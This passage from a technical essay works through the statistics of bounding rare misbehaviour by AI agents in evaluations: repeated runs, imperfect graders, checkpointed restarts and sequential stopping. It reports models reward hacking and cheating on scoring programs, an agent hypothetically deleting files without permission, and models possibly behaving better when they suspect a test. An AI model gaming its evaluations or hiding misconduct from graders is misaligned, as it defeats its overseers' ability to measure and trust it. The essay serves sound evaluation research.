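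METR observed this pattern in task completion, but misbehaviour may follow it too. An agent that behaves well in its first run of a task would then probably behave well in the next nine, and those nine runs would reveal little about how it behaves on other tasks.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians measure how alike repeated runs are with the intra-class correlation, ρ. Suppose each task has its own failure probability, and *p* is the average across all tasks. Then

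ρ = (variance of the failure probability between tasks) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The denominator is the total variance of a single run's result, counting a failure as 1 and a clean run as 0. If every task has the same failure probability, ρ is 0 and a repeat adds as much information as a run of a new task. If the agent always fails on some tasks and never on the others, ρ is 1 and repeats add no information.

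With *m* runs of each task, the variance of the average result is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. Dividing the number of runs *n* by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The same formulas apply to success rates. METR's description of GPT-5 implies a ρ of about 0.67 if the agent succeeds half the time on every task where its results vary. If its success rates on those tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, ρ is about 0.78. With these values, six runs of one task are worth only 1.2 to 1.4 runs of different tasks.

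Suppose the evaluator in the worked example splits the 400 runs across 40 tasks, with 10 runs of each, and sees no failures. The table compares this with 4 runs of each of 100 tasks.

| ρ | Effective runs, 40 tasks × 10 | Upper bound at 95%, 40 tasks × 10 | Upper bound at 95%, 100 tasks × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 211 | 1.4% | 0.97% |
| 0.5 | 73 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.75 | 52 | 5.6% | 2.4% |
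| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 3.0% |

Extra runs of the same tasks soon add little. With 40 tasks and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 40 / 0.5 = 80, and 10 runs per task give 73. Running each task 100 times would cost $500,000 and raise the effective size only to 79.

If an agent always deletes files without permission on 2.5% of tasks and never does so on the others, ρ is 1. An evaluator who draws 40 tasks at random and runs each 10 times has a 36% chance of drawing none that trigger the deletion, and then none of the 400 runs will show it. With 400 different tasks, each run once, the chance is about 0.004%.

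The formula is only an approximation when no failures are seen, because it is based on the variance of an average, while the probability of seeing no failures depends on exactly how failures are spread over tasks. For example, two agents might both have a ρ of 0.5 and complete 10 runs on each of 40 tasks without failing. If the first agent fails about half the time on a few tasks and never on the rest, this record excludes an average failure rate above 3.7%. If the second has half of its failures on tasks where it always fails and the rest spread evenly over all other tasks, the same record excludes rates above 1.4%. The formula gives a limit of 4.0% for both, which is slightly too high for the first agent and far too high for the second.

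The evaluator also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare between tasks. They have to assume a value or borrow one from an agent that did fail. The safest choice is to count each task once, however many runs it had. The resulting bound of 7.2% holds for any ρ, provided the evaluator drew the 40 tasks independently.

Even that condition can fail if the agents share an environment, because leftover accounts like those in AISI's July 2026 incident can also link runs of different tasks.

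### Whether misbehaviour clusters by task

Evidence suggests that some kinds of misbehaviour cluster strongly in particular tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring program or the task's set-up instead of solving the task. o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on METR's HCAST tasks, about 30% of its runs across RE-Bench, and every run of one RE-Bench task.

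METR suggests this happened because the RE-Bench tasks let the agent see the whole scoring function. It also mentions the tasks' difficulty and the different scaffold as possible explanations. All three would affect every run of a task in the same way, making repeats less informative.

A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same pattern. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, so the model had cheated in every run of those tasks.

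Some results suggest the opposite. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in real business software, reports results from running each model three times on an expense reimbursement task. One Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its last, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to path dependence, where early steps in a long workflow affect everything that follows. If long runs generally vary this much, ρ should be lower for them than for short tasks, and repeats would be worth more. But this is only one task, and a third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three runs.

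Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, also found a lot of variation between repeats. They gave agents four scientific tasks under 432 configurations, changing the model, time limit, instructions and other settings. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same configuration. That figure can't be converted into a ρ for tasks, because it comes from comparing configurations rather than tasks, and the longest runs lasted only 20 minutes.

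### How much repetition can buy

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for success on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. They ran each question 64 times with two OpenAI models. ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The runs were short, with a limit of 120 seconds per query.

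The lowest value of ρ may be the most relevant to misbehaviour. It comes from the hardest questions, where GPT-4o's correct answers were rare (6.6%), as misbehaviour is supposed to be. Even a ρ of 0.30 would make the worked example's 400 runs equivalent to only 108 independent runs and raise the upper bound on the failure rate to 2.7%.

A larger set of estimates comes from Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts. LeetCode's judge scored all 15,840 programs. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed about 80% of the time. The median ρ was 0.74, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

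Zhou and colleagues then asked how much more precise a score becomes if the evaluator repeats every problem indefinitely. Let σ² be the variance between problems and μ the average variance between runs of the same problem. With *N* problems and *R* runs of each, the variance of the score is

(σ² + μ / *R*) / *N*

More runs shrink only the second term. Even with infinitely many runs, σ² / *N* remains, so repetition can narrow a confidence interval by at most a fraction of 1 − √ρ. This maximum was 23% for the model with the lowest ρ and 14% for the median model. Doubling the number of problems would narrow the interval by 29%.

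They also found that treating all of a model's runs as one large sample gives an interval of the wrong width. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its 495 runs with the more detailed prompt. Pooling those runs gives an interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for predicting the model's performance on new problems, but only 4.1 points for estimating its performance on the 99 problems tested. In simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the success rate on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

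These problems are much shorter and simpler than multi-hour agent tasks. Each run was a single reply without tools, and Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A higher temperature would probably make repeats vary more. They also say that agents need separate treatment. It is safer to apply their method to long runs than to assume that their figure of 23% holds there.

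### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, argue for buying some repeats instead of running every task only once, even though repeats add so little. They consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each, or 4,400 runs in total. The evaluator can afford only some of these runs and wants to estimate the average score over all 4,400.

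Suppose the evaluator runs each task once and sees 370 successes, or 42%. If all five runs of any given task would agree, the full score is exactly 42%. If every task would instead succeed in exactly two of its five runs, the full score is 40%, and the extra successes were luck. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases with one run per task, so a valid confidence interval has to allow for both, even if the estimate happens to be exactly right.

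Running some tasks a second time helps distinguish two cases. In the first, two runs of the same task always give the same result. In the second, the results differ 60% of the time, so repeating 220 tasks would produce about 132 pairs with different results. Cheng and colleagues use the number of such pairs to decide how wide the interval needs to be.

One test used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, for 16 model configurations. Choosing one output for each of the 880 tasks gave a typical squared error 89% lower than choosing 880 of the 4,400 outputs at random, but the interval was 56% wider. With 1,100 outputs, including 220 repeats, the interval was narrower than the one from random sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

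The method did much worse on agents. Cheng and colleagues applied it to records from the 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Each planned item was a sequence of up to two agent runs, and the evaluator had to set aside enough budget for both. The method's interval was narrower than the one from random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions, so the 30.6% saving may not carry over to long agent runs.

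Zhou and colleagues recommend spending most of the budget on more problems, while Cheng and colleagues recommend spending some of it on repeats, but they are estimating different things. Zhou and colleagues mainly want to know how a model would do on new problems of the same kind, so the choice of problems is the largest source of uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues want the score on a fixed set of tasks and planned runs. If the evaluator covers every task in the set, the only uncertainty comes from planned runs that weren't carried out, and repeats measure how much those runs could change the score.

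In the worked example, if the evaluator planned 400 runs on 40 tasks and completed all of them without a failure, the failure rate for the planned runs is known to be exactly 0%. The failure rate on new tasks could still be 4% or, if ρ is 1, as high as 7.2%. An evaluator comparing two agents on a fixed benchmark may only need the rate for the planned runs, but someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs the rate on new tasks.

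A few repeats also help because ρ can't be measured with one run per task. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per problem. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe a similar check using 10 runs of 100 randomly chosen items. They stop adding repeats when the run-to-run variance divided by the number of repeats is much smaller than the variance between items.

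Small pilots can overestimate ρ. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, Mustahsan and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.43 from two trials per question and 0.30 from 64. The estimate from two trials is probably higher because their formula treats the noise left in each question's average as a real difference between questions. Zhou and colleagues subtract this noise.

Repeats also make more sense when new tasks are expensive. If a new task costs *c*ₚ and a run costs *c*ᵣ, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per task is

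*R* = √((μ / σ²) × (*c*ₚ / *c*ᵣ))

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example has to buy tasks at $2,400 each, METR's base price for an eight-hour task. With runs at $125 and a ρ of 0.5, the formula gives about four runs per task. The $50,000 would cover 17 tasks with four runs each, and if none of those runs failed, the evaluator could exclude failure rates above 10.4%. Buying 19 tasks and running each once would give a bound of 14.6%, while 13 tasks with 10 runs each would give 11.9%. All three bounds are far worse than the 0.75% available to an evaluator who already has 400 tasks.

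### Failures that graders miss

A clean run, which so far has meant one in which the agent did nothing wrong, is in practice one in which the graders found nothing wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports that a drug caused no harm, and the same question applies to clean runs by agents.

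If graders catch a share *s* of failures, a run contains a detected failure with probability *s* × *p*. A clean record puts a limit on that product, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

(bound for a clean record) / *s*

For 400 independent runs, the bound is 0.93% if graders catch 80% of failures and 1.5% if they catch half.

METR's work on reward hacking gives a rough idea of what *s* might be. METR checked the same set of a Claude model's RE-Bench runs both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Inspecting high scores revealed three cases of reward hacking. The language model found two of these and two others. METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

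Two out of three gives an estimate of about 67% for the language model's *s*, which would raise the 0.75% bound to 1.1%. But three cases are far too few to rely on. At 95% confidence, *s* could be as low as 14%, which would raise the bound to 5.5%. METR also describes its language-model monitor as crude, and newer models may do better.

Evaluators can measure *s* more precisely by planting known failures in transcripts and counting how many the graders catch. If the graders catch all 14 planted failures, *s* is at least 81% at 95% confidence, and the bound for 400 clean runs becomes 0.92%. Either estimate could be wrong, so confidence in the combined bound is only 90%. Planting failures requires no new agent runs, so it costs little. But planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, particularly if the agent tries to hide what it did.

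Spending on better grading can lower the bound more than spending on extra runs. In the worked example, adding $25 of grading to each run reduces the number of runs from 400 to 333. If the added grading raises *s* from 50% to 80%, the bound still falls from 1.5% to 1.1%.

Clustering can partly make up for missed failures. If an agent fails in all 10 runs of a task and the grader has an independent 50% chance of catching each failure, the grader will miss all 10 only about once in 1,000 times. Clustering doesn't help if the grader misses the same behaviour every time. In that case *s* is zero for that kind of failure, and a record with no detected failures gives no information about how often it happens.

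### Tasks and behaviour that differ from use

More runs can't show whether the tested tasks resemble the agent's real work. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It found that agents complete messier tasks less often, but success rates don't show whether agents also misbehave more often on those tasks.

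The o3 model reward hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs. At the HCAST rate, 400 independent runs would contain about three cases of reward hacking, which would exclude rates above 1.9% on HCAST. Applying that bound to RE-Bench would understate the rate there by a factor of more than 15. Ten times as many HCAST runs would give a tighter bound for HCAST but would not reduce this error.

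Small changes in a task's wording can also matter. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, found that o3 hacked one task in 10 of 10 runs, but in 3 of 10 when the task included an added instruction about the situation. But when METR told o3 not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, it found almost no effect.

Wiedmann and colleagues also found that the information an agent receives had the largest effect on performance, ahead of the model's size and the time limit. They measured performance rather than misbehaviour, but their finding is another reason not to assume that a result for one set-up holds for another.

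An agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less in tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. In that case, an evaluator should expect a clean record even from a dangerous model.

One partial remedy is to count only the runs in which the agent shows no sign of suspecting a test. In Apollo's tests, the possibility of a test appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Excluding the same share of the worked example's 400 runs would leave about 236 and raise the bound to 1.3%. But an agent can suspect a test without writing it down, and the evaluator cannot exclude those runs.

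## Shorter runs and runs started partway

The worked example's budget covers only 400 runs because each one lasts ten hours. If the evaluator stopped every run after an hour and the cost fell in proportion, the same $50,000 would cover 4,000 runs. The value of the extra runs depends on when in a run the agent tends to fail.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 hours of running time, enough for 100 ten-hour runs or 1,000 one-hour runs. If the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour and no run fails, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate above 0.30% per hour at 95% confidence with either option. An agent with that hourly rate would fail in 2.95% of ten-hour runs, which matches the upper bound calculated directly from 100 ten-hour runs without a failure.

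If the agent never fails before the eighth hour, the short runs are useless, because all 1,000 would finish without a failure even if the agent failed in every ten-hour run.

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, covers the cases in between. The chance that a run is still clean after *t* hours is e^(−*H*(*t*)), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. Observing *n* clean runs of length *t* excludes any *H*(*t*) above 3.0/*n*. If *H*(*t*) is proportional to *t*^*k*, the hourly risk is constant when *k* is 1, rises during the run when *k* is larger and falls when it is smaller. Extrapolating from one hour to ten then multiplies *H* by 10^*k*.

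| Risk of failure during a run | Bound for a ten-hour run from 1,000 clean one-hour runs | Bound from 100 clean ten-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.5) | 0.94% | 2.95% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| Rises in proportion to time (*k* = 2) | 25.9% | 2.95% |
| Zero until the eighth hour | none | 2.95% |

The right-hand column needs no assumption about *k*. The middle column does, and clean one-hour runs contain no information about which row applies.

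Short runs also cost less per hour, because the agent has less context to re-read. At the Opus 4.5 prices used earlier, a 300-turn run without compaction costs about $52 in tokens, while ten 30-turn runs cost about $12 in total. An evaluator with good reason to think the risk is constant should therefore prefer short runs.

### Whether the risk rises during a run

The best evidence on this concerns agents failing to complete tasks, not misbehaving. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that completes half of one-day tasks would then complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

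Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't show this, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per hour of going wrong on hard tasks and 10% on easy ones, and half of the tasks at each length are hard. Its success rates on tasks of one, two and three hours are 70%, 53% and 43%. Read as a single curve, these rates make the hourly risk seem to fall from 30% to 24% to 19%, although it is constant within each task.

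Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In this example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 53%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal for any mixture of tasks with constant risks. If the risk instead rises within each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed more often than one run of a two-hour task does.

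Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no interval that supported a declining risk. For the median model in the newer data, the matching task was about 1.6 hours long, which points to a rising risk. But the matching task was nearly two hours long when Zhao used only tasks with estimated human times. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten frontier models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one that continues, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao calls for experiments with the same task at several lengths.

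*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared agents' tool calls within individual runs with a reference sequence for each task. Successful runs followed the reference more closely than unsuccessful ones, and the gap widened steadily from 10% of the way through a run to its end. Each departure seemed to make the next more likely. An agent that drifts like this might also become more likely to break rules in later hours, though the study didn't measure that.

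Evaluators can collect direct evidence by recording when each failure happens. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting the number of steps until the first violation and testing agents at increasing lengths. Runs that end without a failure still count. For example, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode. It treats agents that reach step 20 without one as "right-censored", meaning such a claim may or may not have come later.

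A censored run provides evidence only about the hours it covers. If an evaluator divides 1,000 hours into 50 ten-hour runs and 500 one-hour runs, and all are clean, then 550 runs cover the first hour, which excludes failure rates above 0.54% for that hour. Only 50 runs cover the last hour. If failures might occur only then, the bound for a complete run is 5.8%, and the 500 short runs do not lower it.

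### What token caps hide

AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its narrow hacking suite only once they could use 10 million tokens or more, so a lower cap would have missed these successes. Because longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, for example, took at least 30 million tokens. The increase from 2 to 14 hours described earlier came from raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

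Newer models gain more from a higher cap. With the 50-million cap, AISI's estimated trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper than with the 2.5-million cap. A cap that has little effect on results when an evaluator chooses it may therefore substantially understate the abilities of models released a year later.

All of these results measure task success, so applying them to misconduct is an inference. The inference is strongest for misconduct that depends on earlier progress. An agent can't delete files inside a network it hasn't broken into, and a capped run that ends before the break-in gives no evidence about what the agent would do next. The inference is weaker for tampering with the scoring program, which an agent can often do in the first few minutes.

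Longer runs don't always reveal more, even about capability. AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical questions, probably because the agent couldn't check its own work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of ten models plateaued on general tasks, although it left out methods that compress the context, which many long runs depend on.

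*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The quality of their solutions kept improving, but at the largest budgets each tenfold increase brought less improvement than spending the tokens on independent attempts. Someone who wants the best solution may therefore do better with several medium-length runs. Those runs don't help an evaluator whose agent will work for ten hours at a time in use, because that evaluator also needs to know about failures in the tenth hour.

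AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of long runs from cheaper ones, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

### Why adaptive stopping can't avoid the problem

Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on what an evaluator can guarantee by watching each run and stopping the uninformative ones to save money. Suppose a run lasts up to *K* steps and the budget is *B* steps. Their theorem considers the case in which the decisive event, such as the first failure, always comes at the last step if it comes at all. An incomplete run then looks the same whether or not the agent would have failed, so the evaluator learns the results only of completed runs. The budget covers at most *B*/*K* of these, however the evaluator chooses which runs to continue.

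The theorem also puts a number on the resulting uncertainty. If the evaluator wants the failure rate across *N* planned runs and can complete only *m*, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimate is at least

(*N* − *m*)(*N* + 2) / (6*N*²(*m* + 2))

The proof assumes that every possible number of failures among the *N* runs is equally likely and derives how well *m* results can predict the rest. With 1,000 planned ten-hour runs and a budget of 1,000 hours, *m* is 100 and the typical error can be 3.8 percentage points or more. If the budget doesn't cover one complete run, the evaluator can't distinguish an agent that always fails from one that never does.

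This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that real failures come late. If they come early, the evaluator can stop each run at its first failure and spend the remaining hours on other runs. But this frees few hours when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 1%, about four of the worked example's 400 runs would fail. Even if all four failed at the one-hour mark, stopping them then would free 36 of the 4,000 hours.

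### Testing a task milestone by milestone

If the interesting part of a run comes late, the evaluator can prepare the state an agent would reach after several hours and start there. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues used this approach to test whether Gemini 1.0 models could complete dangerous tasks. They divided each task into milestones, prepared a starting state for each and ran the agent ten times from every state. On a four-milestone task, two models each made 40 unguided attempts and passed no milestones.

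*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record can certify. The feared outcome is that the agent completes the whole chain, so a clean response is an attempt that doesn't pass its milestone. If the agent passes each milestone with probability *p*, forty clean responses have probability (1 − *p*)^40. Observing them excludes values of *p* above 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Unequal probabilities that fit the record equally well give a lower chance of passing all four.

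The method costs far less than using complete runs. If each milestone took two and a half hours, the 40 attempts would take 100 hours and cost $1,250 at the worked example's hourly rate. Excluding a rate of 0.006% with complete runs would take about 61,000 runs and cost more than $7.6 million.

A deployed agent may try many times, though, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as an attempt and ask how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

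If every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In *B* attempts, such a streak can begin in *B* − 3 places, so the risk is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.006%. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises that limit to 185.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. With *p* at 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same 40 clean responses therefore cover only ten attempts.

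| After an unsuccessful attempt, the agent | Approximate risk in *B* attempts | Attempts covered by 40 clean responses (risk up to 1%) | Clean responses needed to cover a million attempts (risk up to 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns to the start | *B* × *p*⁴ | 169 | about 1,200 |
| keeps its progress | (*B* × *p*)⁴ / 24 | 10 | about 16 million |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the top row and multiplies it by 16 in the bottom row. Real tasks can fall between the two. For example, an intruder whose connection drops might lose its place in the network but keep the passwords it has stolen. An evaluator who isn't sure which row applies should use the bottom one, since an agent with saved files and notes often keeps much of its progress.

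The multiplication also works only for harms that need several successes. Many failures take a single act that could happen at any stage, such as deleting a database. A run is clean only if every stage is clean, so ten clean runs of each of four stages exclude the same overall failure rate as ten clean complete runs. They also take the same number of hours, so the evaluator gains nothing unless it knows which stages it can skip.

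### The assumption behind the certificate

The certificate assumes that the agent's chance of success from a prepared state is at least as high as from any state it reaches in use, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. They also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. This second assumption would be hard to defend for a test like Zero Energy, which has no planted route to divide into milestones.

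It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose that in 5% of deployments the agent finds an administrator's password that gives it access to everything, and in the rest it completes neither of two milestones. Its average success rate is 5% at each milestone. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, but the agent completes both milestones in 5% of deployments.

If successes at different milestones can share a cause in this way, the method loses most of its advantage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo that allows any dependence between parts of a system. For 40 clean responses at 97.5% confidence, the bound excludes only rates above about 9%, which is roughly what 40 complete runs would exclude. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents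 complete the whole task.

### Restoring a state the agent reached itself

One way to make the starting states more realistic is to save them from the agent's own runs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENT-RISK* with two copies of an agent working in relay. The first took up to seven steps, and the second continued in the same workspace for up to eight. The second agent violated the policy in 11.5% of episodes in the live relay, 11.8% to 11.9% when started from the saved handoff state, and 17.8% when started from a clean workspace. The clean start exaggerated the risk, while the milestone estimates that Højmark and colleagues studied could be too low, so an evaluator can't assume that artificial starts will overestimate risk.

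Runs restored from saved states also gave imperfect estimates. In four other comparisons, all with a safety gate that refused risky actions and let the agent try again, the live failure rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the estimate from restored runs. That difference hardly matters when the rates range from 3% to 29%, but an error of that size could hide every failure from an evaluator trying to show that a rate is below 0.75%.

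Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that no number of restored runs can reliably certify an agent if restoring a state can change the failure probability by as much as the gap between the agent's true failure rate and the limit. For an agent with a true failure rate of 0.25% and a limit of 0.75%, that gap is half a percentage point.

Saving and restoring a state is quick. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, took an average of about 4 seconds to save a state and 10 to restore it, across 106 restored branches. Capturing the whole state is harder. RippleCP saves the files and the transcript but not running programs. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, avoids this problem by forbidding background programs, so nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn. That rule would exclude an agent that leaves a model training while it works on something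 else.

The scaffold also has a state. *Business Arena* (2026), which simulates a marketplace over 30 days, reports that the logs and the agent's files are not enough to reconstruct this state exactly. An evaluator who might want to branch from a run therefore has to save it during the run.

Checking a restored state can also miss errors. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from mistakes, compares tool outputs, database values and digital fingerprints of the state before it lets the model act. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs. With the recorded settings, 42 replays passed their checks. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. They still found four cases in which the outputs and verdicts matched but the underlying state did not. The checks in *AGENT-RISK* covered only the files.

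### How many branches a saved state needs

Once a state is saved, the evaluator can start many continuations, or branches, from it. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example believes that failures happen only in the last two hours. The evaluator could run the first eight hours 100 times for $10,000, then spend the remaining $40,000 on 1,600 two-hour branches, 16 from each saved state. These figures assume that every hour costs the same, although the last hours usually cost more because the context is longer.

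If all 1,600 branches were independent and clean, the bound would be 0.19%, compared with 0.75% for 400 complete runs. But branches from one state share eight hours of history, so they resemble repeats of a single task. With the correlation ρ from the previous section, their effective number is 1,600 / (1 + 15ρ). That number is 400 when ρ is 0.2, so branching gives a tighter bound than the complete runs only if ρ is below 0.2. With a ρ of 0.5, the bound would be 1.6%.

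Comparing the outcomes of different choices from a saved state takes many more branches than evaluators usually run. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliably an evaluator can identify the best recovery action this way. Its rule identifies a best action only if the observed gap in success rates exceeds a margin of error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of branches. With 128 branches, the rule identified the best action 97.9% of the time when the true gap was 40 percentage points, but even with 512 branches it did so less than 0.1% of the time when the gap was 6 points.

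With three possible actions, 95% confidence and 512 branches per action, the rule requires an observed gap of nearly 14 points. A gap of 6 points is enough only with about 2,700 branches per action. The rule is cautious, and a sharper test would need fewer branches. But Xu and colleagues say that gaps of 5 to 10 points are typical in this kind of experiment. *RippleCP* found that differences between single pairs of branches could change sign, so it repeated the unstable comparisons.

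Restored runs can also end for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgement. Xu and colleagues ran 864 episodes from 12 saved states in which an earlier attempt had gone wrong. Only 364 reached the program that checks the result, and most of the others ended because the model didn't follow the required format. An evaluator looking for misbehaviour could easily count such runs as clean, although many may have ended before the agent had a chance to misbehave.

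Multilevel splitting, a method from physics and engineering, uses branches to estimate the probability of a rare event directly. As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes it, the tester defines levels that lead towards the event, saves the state of each run that reaches the next level and starts new runs from there. Multiplying together the shares of runs that reach each level from the one before gives an estimate of the event's probability.

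For an agent, the levels might be meeting a permission block, looking for a way around it and using one. Suppose a tenth of the runs in each stage reach the next level, so that the failure rate is 0.1%. With 133 runs in each of the three stages (399 in total), about 13 would reach the next level each time. The evaluator could estimate the failure rate to within roughly a factor of two, or somewhat worse because branches share their history. With 400 complete runs, the evaluator would probably see no failures.

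*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of splitting to language models, using their internal activations to choose which samples to continue. This version returned an estimate of zero less often than the methods it was compared with. For long agent runs, the hard part is choosing the levels. An agent that deletes a database without first meeting a permission block would never pass through the levels in this example, and the evaluator would have used two-thirds of the runs on a different route to failure.

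## Sequential tests that decide when to stop

An evaluator can also save money by ending the whole evaluation once the results are clear. If an agent fails three of its first ten runs, the other 390 runs in the worked example would add little. But the bounds used so far don't allow early stopping. Ray and Thakkar point out that common bounds such as Hoeffding's and Wilson's hold only at a fixed sample size. The same is true of the Clopper-Pearson limit, so the evaluator has to choose the number of runs before seeing results.

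### The error from repeated looks

Suppose an evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 5%. If no run fails, 59 runs are enough. With one failure, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit drops below 5% after 93 runs, and with two, three or four failures it does so after 124, 153 or 181. The evaluator may be tempted to start with 59 runs and extend to the next number each time there is one failure too many.

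Each of these five plans is valid if the evaluator chooses it in advance, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% would then pass at most 5% of the time. But moving to the next plan whenever the agent doesn't pass gives it five chances. To pass at the second look, for example, it needs exactly one failure in the first 59 runs and none in the next 34, which has a probability of 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 2.6%.

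| Look after run | Failures allowed | Chance that a 5% agent first passes here | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 1.1% | 11.7% |

The evaluator would report 95% confidence, but the real chance of wrongly passing this agent is 11.7%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a drug trial before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* considers a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests for a difference at the 5% level at regular intervals. The chance of finding a false difference is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 25% with twenty and 53% with a thousand, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* therefore tells researchers not to stop a trial merely because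 an early result is statistically significant.

The simplest fix is to divide the 5% error rate between the looks. With five looks at 1% each, the total error can't exceed 5%, but the evaluator needs 90 clean runs instead of 59 to pass the agent at the first look.

Some Bayesians argue that no correction is necessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes AISI's framework for stopping evaluations early, relies on the principle that a posterior probability depends only on the data and the prior, not on why the evaluator stopped. The principle is correct, but it does not control how often an agent passes wrongly over repeated looks. An evaluator who starts by considering all failure rates equally likely, and stops once the probability of a rate below 5% reaches 95%, would stop at 58 runs with no failures, 92 runs with one failure, and so on, always one run earlier than in the table.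 An agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% would still pass about 12% of the time within five looks.

The Bayesian test guarantees that at least 95% of the agents that pass will have rates below 5%, if the agents' true rates are distributed as the prior assumes. The related claim that Bayes factors are immune to stopping rules is folklore that holds only under specific conditions, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice. An evaluator who doesn't trust the prior needs a test whose error rate accounts for repeated checks of the results.

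### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

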